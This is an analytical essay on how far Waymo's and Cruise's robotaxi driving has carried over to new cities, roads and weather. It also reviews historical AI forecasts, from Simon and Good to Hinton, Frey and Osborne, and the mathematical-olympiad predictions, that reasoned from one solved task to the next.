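Robotaxis, which carry passengers with no one at the wheel, are the largest test so far of whether a robot's navigation carries over to new places. Their driving has spread from city to city more readily than from one kind of road or weather to another. In late November 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, served 15 American cities, but it was still testing its cars in snow and had taken them off freeways everywhere.

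A self-driving system's operating domain is the set of places, roads, weather and hours in which it may run. In the European Union, the weather limits are part of a vehicle's legal approval, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. A car there must bring itself to a safe state when it reaches the edge of its domain.

### The hardest city or an easy suburb

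Waymo and its former rival Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, chose opposite kinds of places to start. Cruise tested in San Francisco. DeBord reports in *GM is testing its autonomous cars in one of the most challenging* that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that its cars encountered challenging situations there up to 46 times more often than cars in other companies' test areas. Vogt thought it might make sense to begin in the suburbs if dense areas were only perhaps 20 percent harder. Because the gap was so much larger, he expected software built for suburbs to need "a complete tear-up" to work in a city.

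If a hard situation is 46 times as common in San Francisco, one mile there provides as much experience of it as 46 miles elsewhere, which is a good reason to expect faster learning. But "up to" makes the figure an extreme case, and driving in San Francisco provides no experience of snow. Mastering the city would guarantee mastery of a suburb only if everything in the suburb also occurred in the city.

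Waymo began near Phoenix, where it launched a driverless service in the suburb of Chandler in late 2020 (Crowe, 2021, *How Waymo handles autonomous driving in SF*). It stepped up testing in San Francisco in 2021 and has given driverless rides there since 2022. Starting in a suburb did not long delay its expansion to a city, though it may have rewritten much of its software in between.

Cruise also drove in easier conditions in San Francisco than Vogt's figures suggest. Crowe reports that Cruise's 2021 permit for carrying passengers covered five cars, which could drive only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and at no more than 30 mph. Waymo's permit allowed speeds of up to 65 mph but required a person behind the wheel.

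In *No front seat occupants; adventures in autonomous ride services*, Brooks describes three rides he took with Cruise one night in May 2022. The service left out busy areas such as Chinatown. One trip covered 4.8 miles, mostly along streets with almost no traffic, although the most direct route was 2.5 miles. For another ride, the car stopped in a traffic lane next to construction, so Brooks had to walk along the lane to reach it. Cruise had started in the hardest city, but on its easier streets and at its quietest hours.

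### Cruise's expansion and end

In February 2023 Vogt warned against using the years Cruise had spent on research to predict how long its expansion would take. He wrote that Cruise had needed seven years to get one driverless car onto the streets of San Francisco, but had since gone from one city to three in less than 90 days. He said Cruise had shown that its technology could generalise to cities where it had never driven. The remaining work, he said, mainly involved garages, charging, maintenance and remote assistance, and required no further research breakthroughs.

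One forecaster extrapolated Cruise's mileage growth of about tenfold a year to nearly a trillion cumulative miles by the end of 2027. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year.

Cruise stopped driverless operations that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. A 2026 paper from the California State Assembly records that the company lost its permits to offer driverless rides and to test without a driver. General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024, according to the sceptical blog post *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*.

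None of this refutes Vogt's technical claim that software able to drive in San Francisco would need little extra work elsewhere. A crash in San Francisco, the loss of permits and costs to General Motors averaging $588 million a quarter could have closed Cruise even if its software worked well in Texas and Arizona.

The rapid expansion is also weak evidence for the claim. People familiar with Cruise's operations told the *New York Times* that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Vogt replied that this was how often the cars requested help, not how often they received it. Either way, a car with frequent access to human help can start operating in a city where it could not drive alone. A better test would have compared how often the cars needed help in San Francisco and in each new city.

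### Waymo's expansion

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009 and started its first driverless service about 11 years later. *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the dates for the next two cities. CBS News listed five cities in late 2025, and Quartz listed 11 in July 2026. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports the next three openings.

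| Date | Cities added | Total | Time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Phoenix (Chandler) | 1 | 11 years from the start of the project |
| 2022 | San Francisco | 2 | About 2 years |
| 2024 | Los Angeles | 3 | About 2 years |
| By late November 2025 | Austin, Atlanta | 5 | 1 to 2 years |
| By 8 July 2026 | Dallas, Houston, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, San Antonio | 11 | 7 months |
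| 2 September 2026 | Denver, San Diego, Tampa | 14 | 2 months |
| By 3 November 2026 | Las Vegas | 15 | 2 months |
| 2 December 2026 | None | 15 | 1 month |

Waymo added four cities in the five years after Chandler and ten the next year. It still fell well short of its plan, which was more than 20 cities by the end of 2026, including London and Tokyo, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

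The table makes the work on each city look quicker than it was. According to *No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026), Waymo gave its first driverless rides in Denver about ten months after arriving there. In Detroit it took 11 months to begin testing without a person at the wheel. A company that starts on ten cities at once and spends a year on each will open all ten in quick succession. Most of the acceleration since 2025 may therefore come from working on many cities in parallel, which takes money and staff as well as software that carries over.

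Getting permission to operate also takes time. Waymo says in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operating domain, including San Diego, on 21 November 2025. The commission's letter on the request, CPUC (2026), is dated 14 August 2026, almost nine months later. Waymo opened its San Diego service to the public within three weeks of that letter.

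Regulation explains less of the delay in Denver. Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* reports that the state licensed Waymo's cars as "luxury limousines" and let the company certify their safety by ticking a box. The ten months there were probably due more to Waymo's own preparation than to regulators.

### How Waymo prepares a new city

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready*, published in November 2025, describes how the company compares its cars' driving in a new city with a proven baseline, identifies local differences, and adjusts the software where necessary. The company says these differences are "becoming fewer with every city" but gives no count.

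Waymo's driving system carried over to Detroit after the company adapted it to the city. The Arizona Daily Star's *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* reports that Waymo first mapped the streets and set up the software for local conditions, then spent months driving with people on board to monitor the cars. Its first driverless passengers will be employees.

The comparison with a baseline matters because a new city cannot quickly provide enough evidence about rare accidents. If serious accidents happen at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is:

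P(no accidents in n miles) = e^(−r × n)

To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars have fewer than one such accident per million miles, the company would need to drive them about 3 million miles without one. Cars with exactly that accident rate would still have a 5 percent chance of driving that far without one. Sixty cars driving 100 miles a day each would take 500 days to cover the distance.

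Anyone who opens a city sooner than that is relying partly on evidence from other cities. If ordinary driving in Denver looks like ordinary driving in Phoenix, it is reasonable to expect serious accidents to be about as rare. This reasoning fails if the new city has a hazard that the old ones lacked.

A city can be on Waymo's list before the company has fully solved driving there. In Denver, it had 60 cars covering 50 square miles in November. But across all its cities, Waymo has grown from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

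### Freeways

When Brooks first rode in a Google self-driving car, in 2012, it drove him along freeways while the person in the driver's seat did not touch the controls. Waymo did not launch driverless freeway rides until 2025, about five years after it began serving Chandler, even though most people find freeways simpler than city streets because freeways have no pedestrians or junctions. Stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous, so a car whose software cannot determine what to do has no safe default like stopping on a quiet street.

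Driving on freeways remains a separate step in each city. Dallas riders have used Waymo since February 2026, but Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported in August that driverless testing on the city's freeways had not yet begun.

Construction zones caused the most trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the American road-safety regulator, describes six incidents in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

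Despite the fix, three more cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, in the autumn, and another tried to pass police who were slowing the traffic, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 11 November California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in every other state. Road works can also cause errors on city streets. In Denver, someone had moved a road-closure sign, and a car treated it as the edge of the road. Waymo cars have also driven into wet asphalt.

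### Floods and snow

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car could still detect the hazard on a faster road but did not respond to it appropriately. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As a first remedy, it restricted where and when they could drive, using weather forecasts and map changes to keep them away from roads that might flood.

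KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September after updates that included detecting floodwater. On 18 November, floodwater disabled a Waymo car in San Francisco, and a second car blocked a flooded junction. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day and again on 23 November, before further storms. San Francisco was one of the company's most familiar cities, but that experience did not protect its cars from unfamiliar weather there.

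To drive in snow, Waymo needed new hardware as well as new software. Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, TNW reports, while Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, gets less than five. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* says the company collected tens of thousands of miles of data in places such as upstate New York and Michigan, and built heated, self-cleaning sensors. It also trained the software to tell snow, slush and ice apart and to adjust speed and braking when the tyres lose grip.

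The sixth-generation system that includes these changes comes in a new vehicle, the Ojai. Even so, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) says that Waymo was still testing in winter conditions in late November, more than two months after it opened to the public in Denver. Because it opened in September, Waymo could serve the city before it had finished learning to drive there in winter.

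### A skill that an improvement broke

Improving one part of driving can also make another part worse. Waymo's cars are programmed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software then sometimes classified a car stopping for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The rule about giving way had not caused this problem before the prediction method changed.

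Waymo corrected the software in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. The whole fleet runs closely related software, so the correction reached every affected car within two weeks. The original mistake had also spread to the entire fleet, whereas a human driver's bad habit in one city does not spread to drivers in another.

### A faultless ride in about 2014

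Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in a Waymo car in about 2014. In an October 2025 interview, quoted in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, he called the drive perfect and said it had made him think the technology was very close. Waymo's first driverless service opened about six years after the ride.

One faultless ride is weak evidence of reliability, because an unreliable car gives many of them. Suppose one car makes a serious mistake on one ride in ten and another on one ride in 10,000. The likelihood ratio of a single faultless ride is:

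0.9999 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11

One faultless ride is only weak evidence that a passenger is in the better car. The passenger would need 29 in a row to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 in that car's favour. If one car fails once in 1,000 rides and the other once in 10,000, reaching the same ratio would take about 3,300 faultless rides in a row.

Karpathy calls the progress from a demonstration to a product a "march of nines", in which each nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. He estimated, without much confidence, that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or roughly one every two years, compared with one every ten years in Brooks's rule of thumb. At Karpathy's pace, a car that started at 90 percent would need seven to ten years to reach 99.999 percent.

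He expects this gap wherever failure is very costly. For less critical jobs, a demonstration may be much closer to a useful product.

Companies can also offer a product before their cars are reliable enough to drive without help, by having people assist remotely. When a Waymo car cannot determine which lane to take, it can stop and send a request to a remote worker, who picks the lane or even draws a path. Karpathy suspects that these workers do more than passengers realise, though he says he does not know the details of Waymo's system.

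The blog post that quotes him argues that a company that had solved driving would have deployed far more cars than the 2,000 Waymo had in August 2025. The fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 by May 2026, which weakens that argument. But the remedy for the freeway recall included more remote assistance, so people were still part of the system.

### From cars to humanoid robots

Tesla's claim that one approach to vision and planning can serve both its cars and Optimus is plausible for some parts of a household robot's work and much less so for others:

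| Part of the work | Driving | Household chores |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Recognise objects and judge distances on the road | Recognise objects and judge distances indoors, often within arm's reach |
| Moving around | Find a clear path | Find a clear path, and keep balance |
| Acting | Steer, accelerate and brake | Control arms, wrists and fingers |
| Contact | Avoid touching anything | Grip, press and pull with the right force |
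| Examples to learn from | Ordinary drivers produce them on every trip | Somebody usually has to record them specially |

Perception and the methods for turning camera images into a plan could carry over from driving to folding a shirt. Hand control has almost no counterpart in driving. Folding also depends on contact with the shirt, while a driver tries to avoid contact with anything.

The difference in data may matter as much. Drago Anguelov, a vice-president at Waymo, said in a 2021 talk that a self-driving car records many human drivers doing the task it has to learn, and that some other areas of robotics lack this advantage.

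Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Its driverless service operated only in Texas and Florida, and the company claims that its driverless taxis have injured nobody. Federal regulators opened an investigation into its Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

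Optimus was at a much earlier stage, and in October its large-scale practice was still only planned. Success with robotaxis should therefore raise the estimated chance that Optimus will find its way around a home more than the chance that it will do the laundry there. Robots in general were already better at navigation than at tasks like laundry, so progress in driving helps less with the ability that household robots most need to improve.

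Success with cars might still help Tesla build robots indirectly, by providing money, factories, computer chips and experienced engineers. Tesla could measure how much skill carries over by training one robot model that starts from its driving model and another that does not, giving both the same folding demonstrations, and comparing the results.

Smaller changes of machine have also needed separate work. Waymo gave up its self-driving lorry programme in 2023, although this may have been for commercial reasons. It is testing its system in a new model of car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board before letting it drive unsupervised, Quartz reports. It is doing this even though the roads, goal and controls are nearly the same as for its other cars.

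### From missing robotaxis to distant general AI

Some people have made the reverse inference, that if machines cannot even drive, general AI must be far away. Most adults can learn to drive, so a machine that cannot seems to lack something basic. A more careful version of the argument is that a program that could replace any office worker would need many more skills than a driver, and at least one of them is probably harder than driving, so robotaxis should come first.

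The usual reply is that coding and driving tolerate different amounts of error. Suppose a system makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 jobs. A programmer who gives it 100 small coding jobs a day would have to catch and repair a serious mistake about once every ten days, and could still find it very useful. At the same rate, a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis that each give 20 rides a day would make 80 serious mistakes every day, which could be intolerable.

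Companies could have offered robotaxis years ago if cars bounced harmlessly off one another, and there might be no chatbots if a company had to withdraw its chatbot once it had insulted ten people.

The computer that drives a car also has to fit inside it at an acceptable price, while a language model can run on a building full of computers. Developers could therefore improve language models by making them much larger, but they could not realistically do the same with the models that drive cars.

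This reply does not cover all office work. Karpathy thinks writing software for real use resembles driving, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. So slow progress on robotaxis is some evidence about any job where rare mistakes are disastrous. It is much weaker evidence about jobs where someone can check and correct the work, which include a good deal of AI research.

Whether robotaxis have arrived depends on the standard. People can already hail a driverless car in 15 large American cities. But one participant in a 2023 debate defined success as a million ordinary rides a day with nobody ready to take over. Waymo provides 500,000 rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, which is one fourteenth of that number, and it still has remote staff.

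Waymo's operation in those 15 cities also doesn't show that general AI is near. Waymo expanded to them partly by choosing its streets, avoiding bad weather and suspending service when conditions became too difficult. A machine meant to do any job a person can do would have to handle many of the situations that a robotaxi company can exclude.

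## How forecasts built on this assumption have turned out

Forecasters who reason from one solved task to the next have been wrong in both directions. Some expected neighbouring tasks to be solved within a few years, but this took decades or never happened. Others thought a particular task required general intelligence, but a narrow machine later did it.

### Simon's predictions

Herbert Simon presented his and Allen Newell's forecasts for computers to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

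Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes the successes behind these predictions. One program had learnt to distinguish two written characters, and another could prove theorems. One computer designed small electric motors, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play basic chess. Simon warned that there were still very few such programs, but concluded that the range of problems computers could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future".

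IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, almost 30 years after the deadline. The other three predictions are harder to judge. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, but people can disagree about its importance. The music prediction set no clear standard, and Simon said a competent judge already found one computer's compositions interesting. Conversable Economist's version of the fourth prediction ends at "qualitative statements", which would cover almost any theory in psychology. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* gives the full text, which requires statements about the characteristics of computer programs, and most theories did not take that form by 1967.

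A missed forecast date is not in itself evidence against spillover from one task to others. Computers already played some chess in 1957, so in his chess forecast, Simon was partly extending a trend on a single task. His claim about the whole range of human problems depended much more on spillover.

Herbert Simon had a better sense of which tasks would be hard than his reputation suggests. People often quote his 1960 forecast that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve handling rough, irregular surroundings or dealing with others face to face. Simon ranked the tasks by difficulty in roughly the order that Moravec later explained, but his date was decades too early.

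The mathematician I. J. Good relied more openly on the assumption that one success leads to the next. In 1962 he argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought people could probably then build one equal to a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for slightly more. He guessed that such machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. Muehlhauser reports that by 1970 Good had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

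### What Deep Blue's win led to

Bunk's *What the History of AI Tells Us About its Future* recalls that after Kasparov's defeat, it seemed computers would soon beat people at everything, with IBM in the lead. Simon was more careful this time. In Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, he and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata listed areas of great promise for the near future, including medical diagnosis, economic forecasting, earthquake prediction and autonomous vehicles for hazardous places. They expected these advances to come from combining many AI methods, and did not claim that a chess program could do these tasks.

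Simon and Munakata also examined why Deep Blue had improved so much since losing to Kasparov in 1996. Its hardware was about twice as fast, but this made little difference to how far ahead it could search. If a program considers b possible moves at each turn, searching one turn deeper multiplies the work by b. Doubling the speed therefore adds:

log 2 / log b turns

They estimated that b averaged four or five, which gives an extra 0.4 to 0.5 of a turn. They attributed most of the improvement to better knowledge of chess.

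The chess knowledge built into Deep Blue was no use for predicting earthquakes. Murray Campbell, who worked on Deep Blue, explains in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that grandmasters helped choose its opening moves and played against it to find weaknesses. The team also built some of Deep Blue's instructions into chips made for chess. Machine learning was too primitive at the time to help much.

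Some of the engineering did carry over, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*, which says that others have widely applied the machine's architecture in financial modelling and that it inspired advances in data mining and drug development. IndustryWeek's *Thomas J. Watson Research Center* had made similar claims for Deep Blue's performance soon after the match. The method carried over because these jobs also involve evaluating a vast number of possibilities in parallel. But IBM had an interest in making this claim, and its account does not show how much of the work would have happened without chess.

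Computers eventually did many of the other things people expected in 1997, but mostly through neural networks, which learn from data. Bunk describes Deep Blue as a high point of the older approach of writing rules by hand. Forecasters who expected more successes from that approach were wrong about the method, even where computers later managed the predicted task.

### From *Jeopardy!* to cancer care

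In 2011 IBM's Watson beat the two best players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. AI experts considered this even more extraordinary than Deep Blue's chess victory, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. It also seemed more useful, because Watson had learnt to answer questions from large amounts of text, including Wikipedia, and doctors have more medical literature than they can read.

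When IBM turned to cancer care, one of its sales representatives said that Watson for Oncology could identify "even new approaches" to treatment. But an investigation by the health news site STAT found that the system created no new knowledge, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Strickland (2019), in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, found that in many attempted uses Watson had trouble interpreting medical text. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told her that AI systems of the time missed ambiguities and subtle clues that a human doctor would notice.

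By 2018, more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson, according to the trade magazine MM+M. IBM's health division still brought in nearly $1 billion but was not profitable, and the company agreed to sell much of it in 2022.

Developers get faster and clearer feedback on quiz questions than on medical questions, even though the two look alike to a person. *Jeopardy!* has a large archive of old clues with agreed answers, so IBM could quickly test whether a change improved its program. Doctors may disagree about the best treatment for a patient, and the result may take years to appear. A *Jeopardy!* player can also stay silent when unsure, and loses only money for a wrong answer.

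### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Neural networks had recently become very good at recognising objects in photographs, and reading a scan looks like a similar task.

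Both deadlines have passed. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places, and the Mayo Clinic employed about 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The narrower forecast, about image analysis, has done better. Some programs match radiologists in tests on particular findings, such as signs of pneumonia in a chest X-ray. But developers usually train each program to detect only a few conditions, and it may make more mistakes at hospitals whose images it wasn't trained on. Radiologists also advise other doctors, plan scans and carry out procedures. If software makes reading a scan cheaper, doctors may order more scans. So Hinton could have been right about image analysis and still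 have given medical students bad advice.

### Tests that seemed to need general intelligence

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat every human player. He suggested that any program that good would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. The psychologist Eliot Hearst had persuaded him that the best players depend on a general ability to recognise patterns and abstract concepts.

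In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, considered the prediction thoroughly disproved even before Deep Blue's final victory. He pointed out that Deep Blue could choose excellent moves but could not answer even simple questions about the game, such as whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

Hofstadter underestimated narrow programs. Anyone who accepted his reasoning would also have taken a computer's victory at chess as proof that general intelligence had arrived, and so would have expected too much of the computer. Hofstadter himself did not draw that conclusion. After Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov in February 1996, he called it a watershed that had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent.

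Davis later worked with Hector Levesque and Leora Morgenstern on another such test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. A typical question asks what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The researchers thought a machine would need common sense about objects to answer such questions reliably.

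At the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge contest, the best program got 58 percent right. By 2019, language models were scoring above 90 percent. That year other researchers introduced WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 questions in much the same format, and removed many that a machine could guess from patterns in the wording. The best models then scored between 59 and 79 percent, while people scored 94. In 2022, Davis and his colleagues accepted that machines had defeated their challenge, but not that this demonstrated common sense.

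Even so, the high Winograd scores of 2019 were a better sign of wider ability to come than Deep Blue's victory had been. The models that achieved them had learnt from broad text, and larger models of the same kind could soon hold conversations and write programs. A forecaster who dismissed the scores as a trick would have been less prepared for this than one who took them as early evidence of wider language ability.

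Forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, erred in the other direction by predicting success too late. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people when an AI would perform at gold-medal level. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave a median of 2035, and subject experts gave 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6 percent.

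Two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had made a forecast about the same event because they disagreed over how abruptly AI would advance. Christiano put the chance of gold by the end of 2025 below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. At those limits, the likelihood ratio is:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

The result therefore favoured Yudkowsky, but if each man's figure reflected his wider view, the result should only about double the odds that Yudkowsky was right. It was even weaker evidence that general AI had arrived.

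After the olympiad gold medal, AI models made much more progress in mathematics, including GPT-6 Astra's success on FrontierMath 14 months later. The leading models still failed at ARC-AGI-3's games eight months after the olympiad, but then improved rapidly. Forecasters were therefore too early if they treated the medal as proof of general ability, but may have been too cautious if they treated it as irrelevant outside mathematics.

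### Driving without rules

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers could not easily take over. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules a driver follows when turning left across oncoming traffic, because the driver has to deal with so much information.

Early evidence supported doubts about driverless cars. In March 2004, the best vehicle in a desert race for driverless cars covered less than eight miles of a 142-mile course. The next year, five vehicles finished a course of similar length. Google revealed in 2010 that its cars had been driving themselves on public roads, with people on board to take over, and Waymo opened its first driverless service in 2020.

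Levy and Murnane were too pessimistic about whether machines would drive, but their book was still a fair guide to the next decade for anyone choosing a career as a driver. They wrongly assumed that somebody had to write down the rules. Developers could instead train software on examples, without being able to state how a person judges a gap in traffic.

### Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne made the most literal use of neighbouring tasks in their 2013 paper *The Future of Employment*. They first asked experts at an Oxford workshop which occupations computers could fully automate, which gave them yes-or-no labels for 70 occupations.

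Frey and Osborne then described 702 American occupations using nine scores from a government database. The scores measured how much each job required skills such as finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others, which they considered the main obstacles to automation.

Finally, they trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into groups, on the 70 labels and used it to estimate a probability for every occupation. The classifier assumed that jobs with similar scores were likely to have similar labels. In a simplified form, the similarity between two jobs is:

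similarity = e^(−d² / 2ℓ²)

The similarity between two jobs falls as the distance between their scores grows, and ℓ sets how quickly it falls. Similarity is 0.61 at distance ℓ, 0.14 at 2ℓ and about 0.01 at 3ℓ. The classifier therefore gave a job a high probability of being automatable if the experts had labelled its close neighbours automatable, while distant jobs had almost no influence.

Frey and Osborne's paper concluded that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations with more than a 70 percent chance of being automatable, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Newspapers often turned this into a prediction that 47 percent of jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne had estimated only what would be technically possible and did not forecast how many jobs employers would automate.

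"The Future of Employment" tested its classifier by hiding half of the experts' labels and having it predict them from the rest. The classifier did this well, but the test could show only that the experts' opinions followed a pattern in the nine scores, since nobody yet knew which occupations machines would take over. If the experts shared a mistaken belief about creative work, for instance, the classifier would learn it and apply it to other creative jobs.

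The scores also describe what a job demands of a person. Two jobs that both require originality are neighbours on this measure, even if developers have billions of examples of one and hardly any of the other. The classifier gave writers about a 4 percent probability of being automated, and ten years later writing was among the tasks that language models did best. Erdil traces such errors to the statement in Frey and Osborne's paper that what computers can do ultimately depends on a programmer's ability to write suitable rules. Frey and Osborne had cited Google's cars as evidence against Levy and Murnane, so they knew that data could expand what computers could do, but they underestimated by how much.

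Another problem is that workers in the same occupation do different things. A bookkeeper whose software does the sums may still have to explain the accounts to clients. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise for the OECD using data on individual workers' tasks, and estimated that 9 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation.

Employment has not followed the headline figure either. In 2022 Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined occupations often cited as threatened by automation and found little sign that job losses in them had generally sped up. This is weak evidence about what machines could do, because employers may keep people in a job when a machine costs too much.

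Frey and Osborne reappraised their estimates in 2024, after the arrival of chatbots. They accepted that generative AI had weakened two of the obstacles to automation they had relied on, creative and social work, especially where people deal with each other online. They thought work that depends on meeting in person would remain harder to automate.

### The forecasts together

| Forecast | Starting point | Predicted neighbour | Deadline | Outcome | Error |
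|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Draughts, proofs and basic chess | World chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue won in 1997 | About 30 years too early |
| Good, 1962 | An imagined machine as clever as a lizard | Machines that surpass scientists | 1978 | Did not happen by then | Too much spillover |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | How people play chess | Unbeatable chess only with general intelligence | None | A narrow machine won | Too little expected of narrow programs |
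| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Programs that follow written rules | Driving stays with people | None | Driverless service in 2020 | Too little progress |
| IBM, after 2011 | *Jeopardy!* | Cancer care | None | Partners withdrew by 2018 | Too much spillover |
| Levesque and colleagues, 2012 | How people understand pronouns | High scores only with common sense | None | Over 90% by 2019 | Too little expected of statistical learning |
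| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 70 labelled occupations | Automation of similar occupations | About 2023 to 2033 | Writing automated sooner than expected; no general collapse in jobs | Mixed |
| Hinton, 2016 | Recognising objects in photographs | Reading scans better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Success on particular findings | Too much spillover |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The mathematical ability of AI at the time | Olympiad gold | 2035 | 2025 | Ten years too late |

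Some recent forecasts also underestimated progress. Ng's 2016 table omitted most of what AI became known for, and robots completed Holson's household tasks sooner than he expected. Cruise's planned expansion failed partly for reasons unrelated to whether its software worked in new places. Acemoglu's estimate covers the ten years from 2024, which have not yet ended.

In most of these cases the forecaster misjudged the method that machines used or would use. Those who expected too much often assumed that a machine had succeeded at one task through an ability that the next task also required. Levy and Murnane expected too little because they assumed that machines would have to keep working as they did in 2004.

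### Why these cases give no success rate

It would be wrong to count the errors in the table and conclude that this kind of reasoning usually fails. People remember forecasts that failed badly, and few bother to quote someone who correctly said that a program able to sort one kind of parcel would soon sort another. With invented numbers, suppose forecasters make 100 such predictions and 60 come true. If writers later recall one in 20 of the successes and half of the failures, they will list 3 successes and 20 failures:

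3 / 23 ≈ 13 percent

A method that works 60 percent of the time would then appear to work 13 percent of the time.

Some famous failed forecasts may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found numerous errors in the article. In a survey of 67 computer scientists published in 1973, only 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42 percent thought they would take more than 50. The boldest quotations from the period therefore make researchers seem more optimistic than they were.

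In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for everyone else's, so experts disagreed with one another about as much as non-experts did. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

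This collection has its own bias. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from it and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection had links to some of these groups, and Muehlhauser thinks a search in other circles might have found quite different forecasts.

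Armstrong and colleagues recommend judging a single forecast by how well it fitted the evidence at the time, ignoring what happened later. Their main example is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Its organisers thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language.

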